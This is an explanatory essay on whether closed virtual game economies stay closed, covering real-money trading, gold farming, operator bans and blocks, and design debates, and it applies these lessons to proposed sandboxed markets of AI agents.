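# Whether closed virtual economies stay closed, and what this means for sandboxed AI agent markets

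## What does it mean for a virtual economy to be closed?

A virtual economy is the production, exchange and use of scarce digital goods and money inside a game or platform. The best-known ones belong to online role-playing games, in which thousands of people share a world that keeps running when they log off. Players' characters hunt monsters, forge swords, buy houses and pay one another in a currency that exists only in the game. The operator of a virtual economy is the company or body that runs it and can change its rules and records. A virtual economy is closed if the operator does not intend anyone to exchange the economy's money or goods for anything outside it.

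That definition depends on what the operator intends, and players have often acted against that intention. In many closed games, they have sold gold, swords and entire accounts to each other for dollars, a practice called real-money trading. A leak is any exchange or effect that crosses the boundary against the operator's intention. The history of these leaks is now relevant to markets in which AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as negotiating or buying, to reach a goal with little supervision) trade with one another. Some researchers want to keep such markets apart from the human economy, at least during testing, which is similar to what game operators have been attempting since the late 1990s.

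### How a game economy works

Ultima Online, which opened in 1997, shows how a virtual economy works. Simpson (1999) explained the game's economy in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, with help from its developers. Every object in the game was a record in a central database, with entries for its weight, size and quality. The two legitimate sources of new gold were the monsters that characters killed and the computer-controlled shopkeepers who bought players' goods. Gold left the world when players bought things from shopkeepers, especially house deeds, and when they paid rent on vendors, the automated stalls that sold their wares while they were offline. Designers call the sources faucets and the exits drains. A sale between two players is neither, because the gold only changes hands.

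The designers had first planned a fixed stock of raw resources that would circulate forever, with each broken sword releasing its metal for the next one. (Simpson also calls this a closed economy, but the term there refers to the loop of resources, not to outside trade.) The plan failed because players hoarded. One character kept more than ten thousand identical shirts at home. As resources piled up in storage, the server had none left with which to create monsters and treasure, and players hoarded whatever the designers added. The designers gave up on the loop and let the server create new resources at a roughly constant rate and destroy whatever drained away. A programming fault that let players clone gold did worse damage, causing hyperinflation and, for a while, barter. Although the operator wrote all the rules of supply, it could not predict what players would do with the resources.

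Letting players transfer items freely is a less dramatic design choice, but it matters more for closure. Players of Ultima Online could pass any item to one another by sale, by barter or, very commonly, by theft. Free transfer makes an economy lively, but it also lets a player hand over goods in the game after somebody has paid for them outside the game.

The operator has powers that no government has. Castronova (2003), in *On Virtual Economies*, pointed out that it can create or destroy any quantity of any good at almost no cost, so it could hold a price fixed by making more of whatever runs short and buying up and deleting any surplus. It can also rewrite the rules overnight without asking the players, and measure nearly everything that happens on its servers. For example, the *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for April from the space game EVE Online shows that an index of mineral prices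 rose 9% over the month, while the flow of new money fell back to about its February level. The value of property destroyed also rose, which the operator attributed to heavier fighting that included two large battles.

A game's database does not record payments made outside the game. If one character gives another a large amount of gold and receives nothing in the game, the entry is the same whether the giver is a generous friend or has just received twenty dollars by bank transfer. Transfers in which one party gives much more than it gets are called one-sided trades. Much of the difficulty of keeping a game closed is that some of these trades are innocent.

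### Closed, one-way and two-way money

The European Central Bank's *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012) classifies virtual currencies by two links to the ordinary economy: whether people can exchange the currency for real money, and whether they can buy real goods and services with it.

A closed scheme has almost no link of either kind. The ECB's example is the gold in the fantasy game World of Warcraft. Players usually pay a subscription, earn gold by playing, and can spend it only on virtual goods in the game. In a one-way scheme, users can buy the currency with real money but cannot change it back. Facebook Credits, introduced in 2009 and sold at ten US cents each, worked like this. A two-way scheme has both a buying and a selling rate. Users of the virtual world Second Life, for example, could buy Linden Dollars with US dollars and sell them again on a currency market.

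The ECB's classification describes how a scheme is meant to work. It says closed money cannot leave the virtual community "at least in theory", and a footnote adds that there seems to be a black market in World of Warcraft gold, so even the bank's own example of a closed currency was not fully closed in practice.

Two years later, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, built this into its definitions. FATF's *Virtual Currencies* (2014) defines a currency as convertible as long as some people offer to exchange it and others accept. A robust black market can therefore make a "non-convertible" currency convertible, whatever the operator's terms, and the label may need to change over time.

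Even FATF seems to have misclassified one of its examples. It listed Project Entropia Dollars, the currency of a Swedish science-fiction game, as non-convertible. But *Real-Money Trade of Virtual Assets* (Lehdonvirta, 2008) had already described how the game's operator, MindArk, both sold the currency and bought it back, at ten to the US dollar before fees, which makes it a two-way scheme by design. To tell whether an economy is closed, one has to look at what people can do with its money.

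### A ban and a block

An operator that wants a closed economy can forbid players from trading with the outside, or it can build the software so that they cannot make the relevant transfer.

Blizzard's user licence (2024) prohibits players from gathering in-game currency, items or resources for sale outside the game. A player who breaks the rule risks losing access. But the trade still goes through, because players can deliver gold to a paying customer with the same function they use to give it to a friend. Such a ban is only as effective as the operator's ability to notice violations and its willingness to punish them, which is one reason Blizzard also reserves the right to monitor and record players' communications.

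Blizzard has extended its bans to trades with no apparent real-money payment. Mein-MMO's *Be careful from now on who you hand over gold to* reports that the company now prohibits players from swapping gold between different servers or factions of World of Warcraft Classic, or between the Classic and modern versions of the game, and may close the accounts of those who do. Blizzard says gold sellers are often involved in these swaps. In such a swap, one player gives gold in one place and receives gold in another, so each transfer looks like a gift.

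A block, by contrast, prevents the transfer itself. In EverQuest II, a fantasy game from Sony Online Entertainment, players could buy houses from computer-controlled merchants at fixed prices but, as Lehdonvirta noted, could not transfer them to other players. Nobody could sell a house on an auction site because the seller could not deliver it. The same block also stopped players from giving houses to friends.

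Players can also get around blocks. A player who cannot transfer an item may still sell the whole account, including the password, and the buyer then gets everything attached to it. Blizzard's licence forbids sharing an account's login details, but here the operator is again relying on a ban. In practice most operators combine blocks and bans, so it is useful to ask which restrictions in a supposedly sealed economy are enforced by software and which exist only in the written terms.

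### AI agents and the sandbox

In computing, a sandbox is an environment isolated so that what happens in it does no harm elsewhere. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another.

One of their examples involves two personal assistants, each trying to book the same holiday accommodation for its own user. One user cares a lot about being near the beach, and the other wants good public transport. The agents bid and negotiate until one gives way. The other pays it in a virtual currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. Although the agents trade in a virtual currency, the outcome determines which user gets the real accommodation.

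Tomašev and colleagues describe such economies along two dimensions, origin and permeability. Origin is whether people built the market deliberately, for instance as a safe place for experiments, or it emerged as agents spread. Permeability is the extent to which developments inside the sandbox can influence the outside, and vice versa. An agent economy that emerged unplanned and was fully permeable would be the existing economy with AI agents in it.

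Permeability is broader than closure as the ECB defines it. The ECB considers whether money can be exchanged and what it buys, while permeability covers any influence, in either direction, and comes in degrees. A market with no outside trade could still be quite permeable if events in it changed what people did elsewhere.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless as a working market, because the value of what agents do lies in its effects on the human economy. They want to control how permeable the sandbox is, perhaps by giving agents a separate currency that would partly insulate the rest of the economy from high-speed trading. This seems right for a market in regular use, but less obviously so for one under test, where the results may be all that anyone needs to take out.

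They also regard permeability as a collective property that results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls. A game, by contrast, has one operator with authority over every record, while an agent economy spread across many companies may have no such operator. If anything, a game should be easier to close.

### What crosses the boundary

Four kinds of things can cross the boundary of a virtual economy: money and goods, information, harm, and the participants themselves. Each needs different controls, and an operator may stop one while having little effect on the others.

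When a player sells gold for dollars, the gold never leaves the server. It passes from one character to another inside the game, while the dollars pass from one person to another outside it. Only an agreement between the buyer and seller connects the two transfers. Castronova called this "foreign trade" and observed that it is simple to conduct and hard to detect.

Information can enter or leave a virtual economy without a transfer function. When Ultima Online players discovered how to clone gold, the knowledge spread through fan websites, and Simpson estimated that every subscriber would hear of such an exploit within hours. A web search at the time found almost 8,000 pages about the game, some more up to date than the developers' internal documents. Information also flows back into the game, since the prices and offers that players post on outside sites affect what they do when they log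 back in.

Harm can also travel in either direction. Lehdonvirta described how fraud outside a game burdened its operator: people who bought EverQuest items on eBay that never arrived or did not match the description complained to Sony, which had taken no part in the sales. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about harm that starts inside. They cite as a warning the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in the US stock market in which automated trading programs seem to have played a central role. A similar collapse among AI agents, in a permeable market that nobody had designed, could spill over into the real economy.

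Players cross the boundary of a game every time they log in or out, and they bring their outside interests with them. In Castronova's 2001 survey, about a third of EverQuest's adult players spent more time in a typical week in the game than in paid work, so labour moved between the two economies even where money did not. Some of the first people who tried to corner Ultima Online's market in magical ingredients worked for a rival games company. The operator also doesn't always know who is who. An Ultima Online subscriber could have up to five characters on each of about fourteen worlds, and could use one purely to enrich another. Similarly, an AI agent that bargains for a human user has goals that come from outside the market, even if its currency does not.

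### How to tell that an economy has not stayed closed

A virtual economy has failed to stay closed if strangers can repeatedly exchange its money for dollars at a stable rate that they can look up beforehand and that is roughly the same from one seller to the next. A single sale between two acquaintances is a leak, but it would be odd to say that it had opened the economy. A stable rate requires that buyers and sellers can find each other, that sellers can deliver, and that enough of them keep their promises. It also changes the position of players who never sell anything, because they could now exchange every coin they earn for dollars. EverQuest, launched in 1999, had a busy eBay market in accounts, items and currency in less than a year.

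Without a price series, one can count the offers to sell a world's goods for real money. In April 2005 Lehdonvirta found between 13 and 33 auctions a day on eBay's US site for goods and accounts from Habbo Hotel, a virtual world for teenagers with about four million monthly users. A search for EverQuest goods on a single specialist site returned 2,247 results, though the game had fewer than half a million subscribers. The comparison is rough because it counts listings rather than completed sales and uses different sites. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, which suggests that closure, too, is a matter of degree.

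Failing to find outside trade is weaker evidence about whether a virtual economy is closed than finding it. Lehdonvirta found no EverQuest goods on eBay, because Sony had persuaded eBay to remove them, but found 2,247 offers on a competitor's site. Some outside trades also involve no money. On a Finnish auction site, Lehdonvirta often saw people offer Habbo Hotel goods for goods in another game, RuneScape. An observer who tracked only dollar prices would have missed these trades, and so would either game's operator if it looked only at its own records.

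An outside price is also evidence only about money and goods. Evidence that information has escaped would be the market's secrets, such as a working exploit, turning up in places where only a participant could have put them. Evidence that harm crosses the boundary would be shocks on one side regularly preceding trouble on the other. This could happen even if nobody outside has ever wanted to buy the market's currency.

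## How did game money come to have a price in dollars?

Players were paying cash for game goods long before they could auction them online. *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading* (Heeks, 2010) traces the practice back to at least 1987, when players of small text-based worlds paid one another for items and for help in improving their characters. In the late 1990s, Ultima Online and EverQuest attracted hundreds of thousands of players, and eBay let strangers bid on each other's game goods. The first of these auctions took place around 1999, according to the World Bank's *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist, 2011), when some players listed their goods and, perhaps to their surprise, received bids. The winners paid by cheque or money order and collected their goods in the game.

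Most buyers were short of time. Dan Hunter, a legal scholar at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton in 2005 that it was hard to reach new places in a virtual world while holding down a job, but $20 would buy the powers needed to explore. Heeks described the trade as an exchange between people with more money than time and people in the opposite position. The trade depended on operators making gold slow to earn, since nobody would have paid for gold the game gave away.

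### Tolerance at Electronic Arts, a ban at Sony

Electronic Arts, which ran Ultima Online, welcomed the auctions. It announced in April 1999 that bids for accounts were reaching thousands of dollars, and that this "redefines the meaning of online trading". According to Lehdonvirta, the company neither changed its licence to forbid the sales nor asked eBay to remove them. It said it was not liable for scams and advised players to be careful.

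Sony took the opposite course with EverQuest. Many players had complained that buying goods was cheating, and in early 2000 the company banned such sales in its licence agreement. McQuaid, of Sony's studio Verant, told OC Weekly that the company was not searching for sales but would act on any it came across. *This Could Be A Vanguard Fan Site* (AFK Gamer, 2007), a player's chronology, cites a report of more than 1,500 EverQuest auctions on eBay before the ban. *Ebay bans EverQuest auctions* (Asher, 2001) reports that eBay took down about 4,500 at Sony's request in January 2001. If both counts are right, the number of listings had roughly tripled.

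The Register's *Whatever happened to the Everquest auction suit?* (2001) reported that Verant had persuaded eBay to remove EverQuest auctions on copyright grounds. Some players responded by threatening a class action, claiming on their website a right to "freely sell your time" (Smith, 2001, *Everquest class action threat over auction spat*). Within three weeks the suit was on hold. In 2007, eBay announced a wider removal of virtual goods, saying that sellers must own the intellectual property they sell. Game Developer's *eBay to suspend all virtual item auctions* noted that plenty of World of Warcraft and Ultima Online goods were still on the site at the time.

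### Castronova's measurements of EverQuest

News of the 2001 removal caught the attention of Edward Castronova, then an economist at California State University, Fullerton. In *Virtual Worlds*, Castronova (2001) treated Norrath, the world of EverQuest, as a country and tried to compile its economic statistics. To keep the study independent, he did not ask Sony or Verant for data. He spent about four months in the game, took prices from public websites and auctions, and surveyed players through two message boards, which drew 3,619 responses in about 48 hours. Readers of such boards tend to be keener players with more advanced characters, so he counted the characters on the servers and weighted the answers to match.

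To estimate the exchange rate, Castronova collected 616 auctions of platinum pieces, the game's currency, from various sites between May and September 2001. He used only auctions that had finished with an obvious winning bid. The price averaged $0.01072 per platinum piece, falling from $0.0133 in May to $0.0098 in September.

The hourly wage took two more steps. Respondents reported how much cash each of their characters held, what its equipment would fetch in the game, and how many hours they had put into it. This gave Castronova usable data on 7,397 characters. He then ran a regression of wealth on hours, which estimates how much more wealth goes with each extra hour of play. The answer was 319 platinum pieces, so:

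319 platinum pieces per hour × $0.01072 per platinum piece = $3.42 per hour

(The paper misprints the exchange rate as platinum pieces per dollar, but the multiplication only works with dollars per platinum piece.)

A cruder calculation from the same survey gives a similar result. The average main character had taken 792 hours to develop and owned 7,678 platinum pieces in cash and equipment worth another 199,088. Dividing total wealth by hours gives 261 platinum pieces, or $2.80, per hour. The regression figure of 319 platinum pieces per hour was worth $4.24 at the May exchange rate and $3.13 at the September one.

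However, nobody was paying these players $3.42 an hour. Cash made up less than 4% of the average main character's wealth, and the rest was equipment. The owners had valued this equipment themselves, which was sometimes difficult because certain very valuable items could not be transferred. To earn the "wage", a player would have had to find buyers for all their equipment.

Castronova calculated that someone playing 80 hours a week would generate $273.60 a week, or more than $12,000 a year, when the US poverty line for a single person was $8,794. He saw little reason to doubt that some players could live on this. That seems right, but only for a small share of Norrath's some 400,000 players. On one ordinary Thursday, he found about $9,200 of completed item and account auctions and $3,700 of currency sales on a single website. If full-time players had made all those sales, the proceeds would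 have supported about 330 of them at his rate, though there were other sites too.

### Was Norrath as rich as Russia?

Castronova's best-known result is that output per head in Norrath was $2,266 a year, roughly equal to Russia's and 77th in the world. He derived it from the market in accounts, which players usually advertised by the level of their main character (a number that rises with experience). From 651 auctions, he estimated that each additional level raised the price by about $13. He combined this with survey data on how quickly players gained levels, which implied that all the players in Norrath together created about $15,000 of value per hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that is about $131 million, close to the $135 million in the paper.

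The $2,266 figure comes from dividing that total by about 60,000, the average number of people in the game at any moment. Dividing by the 400,000 players instead gives about $340. Neither player count is quite like a national population. The 60,000 are in effect people who never log off, whereas a country's output per head also covers the hours its people spend asleep.

The $2,266 output figure also fits badly with the $3.42 hourly wage. Spread over 8,760 hours, it comes to about 26 cents per hour of play, one thirteenth of the wage. If every hour had produced $3.42, Norrath's annual output would have been about $1.8 billion. Part of the gap arises because accounts sold at a discount. Most went for $500 to $1,000, although the average main character's possessions alone were worth about $2,200 at the exchange rate. Castronova attributed the discount to buyers giving up the freedom to choose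 a character's name, looks and abilities. That discount cannot account for a factor of thirteen, so at least one of the two estimates must be far off.

The comparison with Russia shows that players were spending their time on things for which other people would pay substantial sums, but not that they had Russian incomes. The sales on that one website came to about 3.5% of estimated output, and most goods in Norrath probably never sold for dollars. Valuing all of them at auction prices assumes that the price would hold if everyone tried to sell. Castronova also pointed out that a platinum piece was worth more than a yen or a lira, but the size of a currency unit is arbitrary, so this is not evidence of wealth. In his later paper, he called the output figure a "pseudo-GDP".

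His exchange rate is much more reliable because it comes directly from bids for the currency. All of those bids came after eBay had removed the listings, so the trade had survived on other sites.

### From spare-time selling to gold farming

In the first years of the trade, a typical seller was an American player who made gold in the evenings, sometimes with a friend or two. Gold farming, the production of game money or items to sell for real money, became a business when sellers started to hire workers. Heeks (2008), in *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"*, described two ways this happened. US traders looked for cheaper labour abroad, and by 2002 one firm was using workers in Mexico. In South Korea, entrepreneurs converted internet cafés into gold farms for the local market in 2001, and around the same time Chinese workers began producing for Korean and Japanese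 players. East Asian governments had invested heavily in broadband after the 1997 financial crisis, and some of the people who lost their jobs in the crisis had opened gaming cafés or filled their time with games. Heeks thought the number of farms probably grew from dozens to thousands, starting around the end of 2003.

Almost all the workers were men aged about 18 to 25. At first they were often gamers or students, but increasingly they were migrants from the countryside. They worked 10 to 12 hours a day for around $150 a month, plus food and lodging that were often poor. Employers usually paid them by the amount of gold they produced. Some killed monsters, some gathered materials, and others stored the gold or delivered it to customers' characters. Farms also offered power-levelling, in which staff use a customer's password to play the character until it reaches an agreed level.

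Heeks put worldwide employment in gold farming at about 400,000, with perhaps 85% in China. He got there by averaging press estimates that ranged from 100,000 to 500,000 for China alone, and admitted that his figure for China's share had a very weak basis. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographies of gold farming* later used data from the marketplace PlayerAuctions and found that China dominated the production of currency and items, but most accounts came from elsewhere.

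Brokers bought game money from the farms and sold it to customers. The largest was Internet Gaming Entertainment (IGE). The E-Sylum's *Play Money Getting More Real All the Time* (2004) quoted a Wired report that IGE had more than 100 full-time staff in Hong Kong and the United States, who processed hundreds of thousands of orders a year. A spokesperson told the trade publication Game Developer that IGE had about 420 employees, half of them in trading, and that it did not directly employ anyone to collect gold or items. It bought from independent farmers and resold. Venus Patrol's *Behind the Frontlines of the Virtual Economy Mavens* (2008) quoted the journalist Julian Dibbell, a former trader of game goods, who described a company with 500 employees and more than a quarter of a billion dollars in trades. Heeks cited an estimate by IGE's own president that the company had 60% of the market.

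Heeks used economies of scale to explain why farming stayed small while brokerage grew. Each additional worker needs a computer (or half of one, with two shifts), an internet connection and a game account, and doesn't kill monsters any faster in a larger group. A large farm therefore has little advantage over a small one, and is easier for tax officials and game companies to notice. A broker's website, payment system and advertising cost about the same for a hundred customers as for a hundred thousand. A few young men with computers could produce gold as cheaply as anyone, as long as somebody else found the buyers.

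At least one farm reportedly used forced labour. Vincent (2011) interviewed Liu Dali, a former prisoner at the Jixi labour camp in north-east China, for *China used prisoners in lucrative internet gaming work*. Liu described breaking rocks by day and playing online games by night. He said that hundreds of prisoners had to do this and that guards physically punished those who missed their quotas. He had also heard guards claim takings of 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, or about $750 to $900 according to *Chinese prisoners forced to play online games* (Maclean's). Divided among hundreds of prisoners, that is at most a few dollars each a day, which is plausible compared with the ordinary farm wage. But this is one man's account, and his figure for the takings is second-hand. It doesn't show how common the practice was.

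### Falling prices and uninformed buyers

Game currencies lost most of their dollar value as farming spread. Heeks compared prices in eight games in June 2005 and November 2009 and found an average fall of roughly 85%, weighted by subscribers. In World of Warcraft, the price of 100 gold fell from $10 to $0.84. EverQuest's currency had started falling earlier. At Castronova's 2001 rate, 100,000 platinum pieces would have been worth $1,072, but they cost $40 by June 2005 and $24 by November 2009. One currency in the sample, Final Fantasy XI's, rose by 18% while the game's operator was working hard against farmers.

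Inflation inside the games does not fully explain the fall in dollar prices. A million RuneScape coins fell from $10 to $4.50 over the same period, yet a basket of goods in the game cost only about 5% more in November 2009 than in September 2006. Heeks attributed the devaluation mainly to competition, as new firms undercut the old ones. Farmers also became more productive. In the early years, a World of Warcraft farmer made 200 to 300 gold in a 12-hour shift, worth $20 to $30 at the 2005 price. Later, farmers could fairly easily make 100 gold an hour, but the 1,200 gold from a shift would have sold for only about $10 at the 2009 price, so customers were paying less for each hour of a farmer's work.

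Buyers were also taking a considerable risk. They could easily find out the going price but could not tell who the seller was or whether the gold would arrive. Heeks called this a textbook case of information failure. Customers complained of late or partial deliveries, and some lost the gold or their accounts when the operator intervened. One review site had rated more than 400 traders and given only five a score above 7 out of 10. Sellers responded with testimonials, refund promises and credit-card logos, but these were weak evidence that a seller was reliable.

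Heeks estimated how much trade this uncertainty prevented by comparing spending of about $10 a year per player on the unofficial market with $46 on an exchange that Sony later ran for EverQuest II. The difference suggests that the risks suppressed up to 78% of the trade, although some of the extra spending must have come from people who were happy to buy once buying was allowed and convenient.

Players could sell game gold for dollars, but selling was harder than buying and brought in much less than the advertised price. In early 2010, 1,000 World of Warcraft gold cost about $10 to buy, but a player selling it got only $2 to $4.50, and most sites did not buy gold at all. Heeks compared this to the black market in a country whose currency is not convertible.

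### How large was the trade?

Nobody had sales records for the whole market, and estimates vary widely. In 2004, Castronova added reported eBay sales to sales on the Korean site itemBay and got a total of more than $100 million a year. He told New Scientist, whose report is preserved in Protein's *Virtual Gaming Goods Top $100 Million*, that a year earlier he would have guessed $20 million. He called the 2004 estimate conservative because it left out China and Japan.

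techpartner.news' *Online games spawn own economy society* gave a range of $200 million to nearly $900 million for the trade in 2005. Figures of around $880 million, near the top of this range, appear several times in the literature. IGE's managers estimated more than $900 million for 2005 and over $7 billion by 2009, according to San Antonio Current's *Virtual wealth is a real-world asset when the price is right*. The company's president told Knowledge at Wharton that the 2005 total could reach $1.5 billion. IGE probably saw more of the trade than anyone else, but it also had an interest in making the market look big.

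In 2008 Heeks estimated the yearly value of the trade in several ways. Multiplying 20 million subscribers by the $10 a year from player surveys gives $200 million, and using the $46 from Sony's exchange gives $920 million. He also assumed 150,000 workers at $145 a month and doubled the wage bill to cover overheads, which gives about $520 million, or $1.4 billion with 400,000 workers. His best guess was $500 million, probably not less than $200 million and quite possibly more than $1 billion. Two years later he leaned towards the upper end.

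The latest of these estimates is also the most credible. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist, in their World Bank report, put the gross revenue of third-party gaming services at about $3.0 billion in 2009. Rose (2011), in *MMO 'Gold Farmers' Make Up 85% Of $3B 'Gaming Services' Industry*, attributed 85% of this to gold farming and 15% to power-levelling. The total excludes operators' own sales to players. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist reviewed the earlier guesses, then calculated their own figure from player surveys, including large ones in South Korea and China, markets that Western estimates had mostly missed. This wider coverage probably explains much of why their figure is six times Heeks's best guess. Their figure is still less than half of what IGE had predicted for that year.

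Most of the $3.0 billion stayed in the developing countries where the work was done, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capturing economic value* (2011). Coffee-growing countries, by comparison, received only $5.5 billion of a $70 billion market. The number of workers is less clear. IFC (2011), the World Bank's private-sector arm, announced that more than 100,000 people were earning a living from online games and small paid web tasks combined. That is far below Heeks's 400,000 for gold farming alone, though IFC's figure is a minimum. Most gamers surveyed by the publisher IGN said they despised and avoided sites like IGE, but some might have been unwilling to admit being customers, in which case even $3.0 billion could be too low.

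## Why did rules against selling game money fail?

Players kept buying and selling game money after operators banned it, closed accounts and went to court. DFC Intelligence, a games research firm, wrote in 2007 that these efforts "cannot really claim success" in stopping the trade. Some operators also blocked Chinese internet addresses from their American and European servers. According to Scientific American's *Chinese Prison Inmates Forced to Moonlight as World of Warcraft "Gold Farmers"*, gold farms could get around this by routing their connections through elsewhere.

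Tobold, a blogger who wrote about online games, pointed out in *Preventing asymmetric trade* (2009) that operators had banned the payment for gold, which they could not see, but not its delivery in the game. They allowed delivery because they wanted players to be able to give gold to friends and relatives. Tobold thought that such a policy could not possibly work.

### From gifts to an outside market

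Randy Farmer, who helped create the 1980s virtual world Habitat, argued in Habitat Chronicles' *KidTrade* (2004) that outside markets grow out of ordinary design decisions. He described six steps:

1. The operator lets players give things to one another. Experienced players start handing powerful goods to beginners, which is known as twinking.
2. The operator lets one person have several characters on a server. That person can now pass goods between them (muling), typically to get around limits on storage.
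3. Players can send each other private messages. With some trust, two gifts become a trade, in which one player hands over a sword and the other hands over gold.
4. The operator adds a trading window that swaps both players' goods at once, so strangers can trade without trusting each other.
5. Some goods are scarce, and enough people want them. Players start selling them on eBay and similar sites. They need trust again, because the trading window handles the sword but not the dollars.
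6. Somebody builds machinery in the game that connects it to the outside market, and the need for trust goes away once more. Farmer's example was Gaming Open Market, which put deposit and withdrawal machines into Second Life.

Muling looks more like a side effect than a necessary step, since players limited to one character each could still end up selling game money on eBay. The other steps explain why bans tended to come too late. Operators had good reasons to add gifts, messages and safe trading, because players like these features for their own sake. When people began offering dollars for game money, sellers could already use the same features to deliver it.

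Farmer argued that the sequence was not inevitable, because designers chose the features and could choose others. His alternative, KidTrade, came from an unbuilt children's game. Each paying member would receive random toys at regular intervals and swap them one for one in an anonymous marketplace. There would be no currency and no gifts, though a child could lend a toy to a friend for perhaps 20 minutes. In spring 2005, when Sony announced its own exchange, Farmer responded with Habitat Chronicles' *Sony Slides to the Bottom of the Slippery Slope* (2005).

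KidTrade was meant to make delivery unreliable. An eBay seller has to get the goods to the right buyer and be able to confirm that they arrived, but Farmer's marketplace hid who had traded with whom. If a seller offered a popular toy for a piece of junk agreed with the buyer, the toy would go to a stranger who had already made the matching offer. With a million toys of 100 types, and a tenth of them on offer, there would be about 20 offers for each of the 4,950 possible pairings.

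Readers soon found ways around Farmer's design. A buyer and seller could agree by telephone on a swap so bad that nobody else would have proposed it. Cory Ondrejka, one of the critics, observed that a buyer who could already get the toy for junk would have no reason to pay dollars, so matching offers would probably be missing when they were needed. Another reader suggested that toys which players had repainted or altered could serve as markers for a deal. Ondrejka conceded that a market flooded with every possible offer would defeat the attack, but doubted that it would be much fun. Players could also sell whole accounts, which Farmer relied on a ban to prevent.

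In Habitat Chronicles' *KidTrade-inspired designs* (2005), Farmer claimed to have shown that a resistant economy was possible, and said the big question was whether one could be fun. The first claim seems too strong, because he had not tested the design on players.

### Tobold's proposal and Koster's objections

Three years later, Raph Koster, the designer of Ultima Online, quoted Farmer's steps in an argument with Tobold prompted by the launch of Live Gamer, a service for approved real-money trading. According to Engadget's *The great RMT debate* (2007), Koster thought the launch made sense because nobody could eradicate the trade, while Tobold considered the trade one more design problem to overcome.

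Tobold proposed preventing players from giving or sending gold to one another. They would still buy and sell goods through the auction house, but anonymously and without seeing the asking prices, so that a gold seller could not deliver 1,000 gold by "buying" a customer's worthless rock. He admitted that this would also stop players from sending money to friends and guild mates. He thought game companies lacked only the will to do it.

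In *Does trading suck?*, Koster replied that the operator could not control the dollar payments, so it would have to block everything one player could do for another, including healing and joining a group, since people paid for those too. Tobold objected that he wanted to block only one-sided trades. In *Digging more into RMT*, Koster then argued that software could not identify them.

One reason is that the software could not reliably distinguish a gift to a friend from a delivery to a customer. Koster thought that a server could track relationships, such as how long two players had been in a guild together, but that no automated system would ever do this with complete accuracy. When a reader later suggested punishing buyers, Tobold answered that the operator could not tell them apart from people who had received an unsolicited gift. He recalled that somebody in Star Wars Galaxies had once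 sent counterfeit credits to random players, and that some of these innocent players were then banned.

Paid services are even harder to detect, because no item or gold has to change hands. If a customer pays someone to follow them around and heal them, the server records an ordinary group. Edery, in *MMORPGs*, passed on an estimate that the average level in World of Warcraft sold for $8. Koster said trade flourished in Asian games whose currencies players could not transfer. Zheng (2026), who interviewed four Chinese gold farmers from World of Warcraft Classic, notes that people make money from games without a currency by selling levelling, equipment farming and achievements.

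Koster also argued that the software cannot value goods as players do. Ultima Online priced a tub of black dye at about one gold piece, the same as any other dye, but at one point black dye sold for hundreds of dollars on eBay. A check based on the game's prices would have approved a swap of black dye for blue. Conversely, an item the game rates highly may be almost worthless to a character who is about to outgrow it.

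Tobold answered the question of value with the analogy of a builder who charges a politician $1,000 for a renovation independently estimated to be worth $50,000. Everybody would suspect a favour in return. Koster replied that such deals happen constantly and that people disguise them. The analogy helps Tobold with goods that are traded every day, because their recent prices provide an independent estimate, but it doesn't help much with black dye.

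Koster's broader claim that all trades are asymmetrical is less convincing. He meant that each side values what it gets more than what it gives up, which is true of any voluntary trade. But Tobold was talking about trades in which one side gives far more than the market price, and many trades are not like that.

### Substitute currencies

Even if an operator blocked every transfer of gold, players could pay each other in something else. Koster had seen this happen in early text-based games when inflation ruined the official money, and again in Meridian 59 and Ultima Online. A substitute currency has to be very portable, common enough for people to use, scarce enough to keep its value, and freely tradable. He thought even fluff from a bathrobe pocket could qualify. Players could also barter.

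Readers of Koster's *DeRMTingWoW* discussed a milder restriction, under which each gold piece could change hands only three times. One objected that a fresh coin would then be worth more than a used one. Players would pay each other in some other good and keep gold for the computer-controlled shopkeepers, and gold sellers would switch to selling that good. The reader who had proposed the limit replied that it could apply to every object, which would leave nothing durable to use as money.

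Koster did not discuss one weakness of substitutes, which is that shopkeepers accept only gold. Many people bought gold to pay them. In 2005, a player commenting on a website run by the researcher Nick Yee described buying 300 gold to get a riding animal at level 40. The player worked full time and had struggled to save up for the same purchase on an earlier character. Bathrobe fluff would not have helped unless the player could sell it for gold in the auction house. An operator that stopped gold from passing between players would therefore protect what its own shopkeepers sell, but not the goods that players trade among themselves.

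### Ending the trade or shrinking it

Koster concluded that the only way to eradicate all real-money trading was to eradicate player interaction. A commenter on the post, evidently Tobold, pointed out that even this would not be enough, since players could still give a company their passwords and have it play for them. The commenter compared the goal to a politician's promise to eradicate crime, which at best reduces it, but added that a 90% reduction would be very welcome.

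A block on gold and items may not be able to reach that target. Power-levelling made up 15% of the trade in 2009 by Rose's figures, so even stopping every sale of gold and items would have fallen short, and some of those customers would presumably have paid for levelling instead. Still, a reduction close to that size would have been far more than bans achieved.

Tobold (2007), in *A thought experiment on RMT*, described a "low-RMT" World of Warcraft in more detail. Bidders in the auction house would see how many copies of an item were for sale and its average price over the past 30 days, but not the sellers or their minimum prices. Sales at more than five times the average price would wait for an employee's approval.

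Tobold's version leaves a gap because a bidder pays their own bid and gets the copy with the lowest minimum price. A customer could list a rarely traded item at a very low minimum price, making it the cheapest copy, and the gold seller could then bid far more than it is worth. The five-times limit slows this down. If the item normally sells for 10 gold, each sale can transfer at most 40 gold above the item's value, so delivering 1,000 gold would take 25 sales.

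By 2009 Tobold preferred to route all trade between strangers through a computer-controlled merchant, whose prices would fall as its stock grew. Players would be able to share goods directly only between accounts linked by something like a credit card. He noted that Guild Wars already had such a merchant for trade goods. But a commenter on Koster's blog mentioned that people sold Guild Wars gold for real money, so the example shows that the merchant was workable, but not that it stopped real-money trading.

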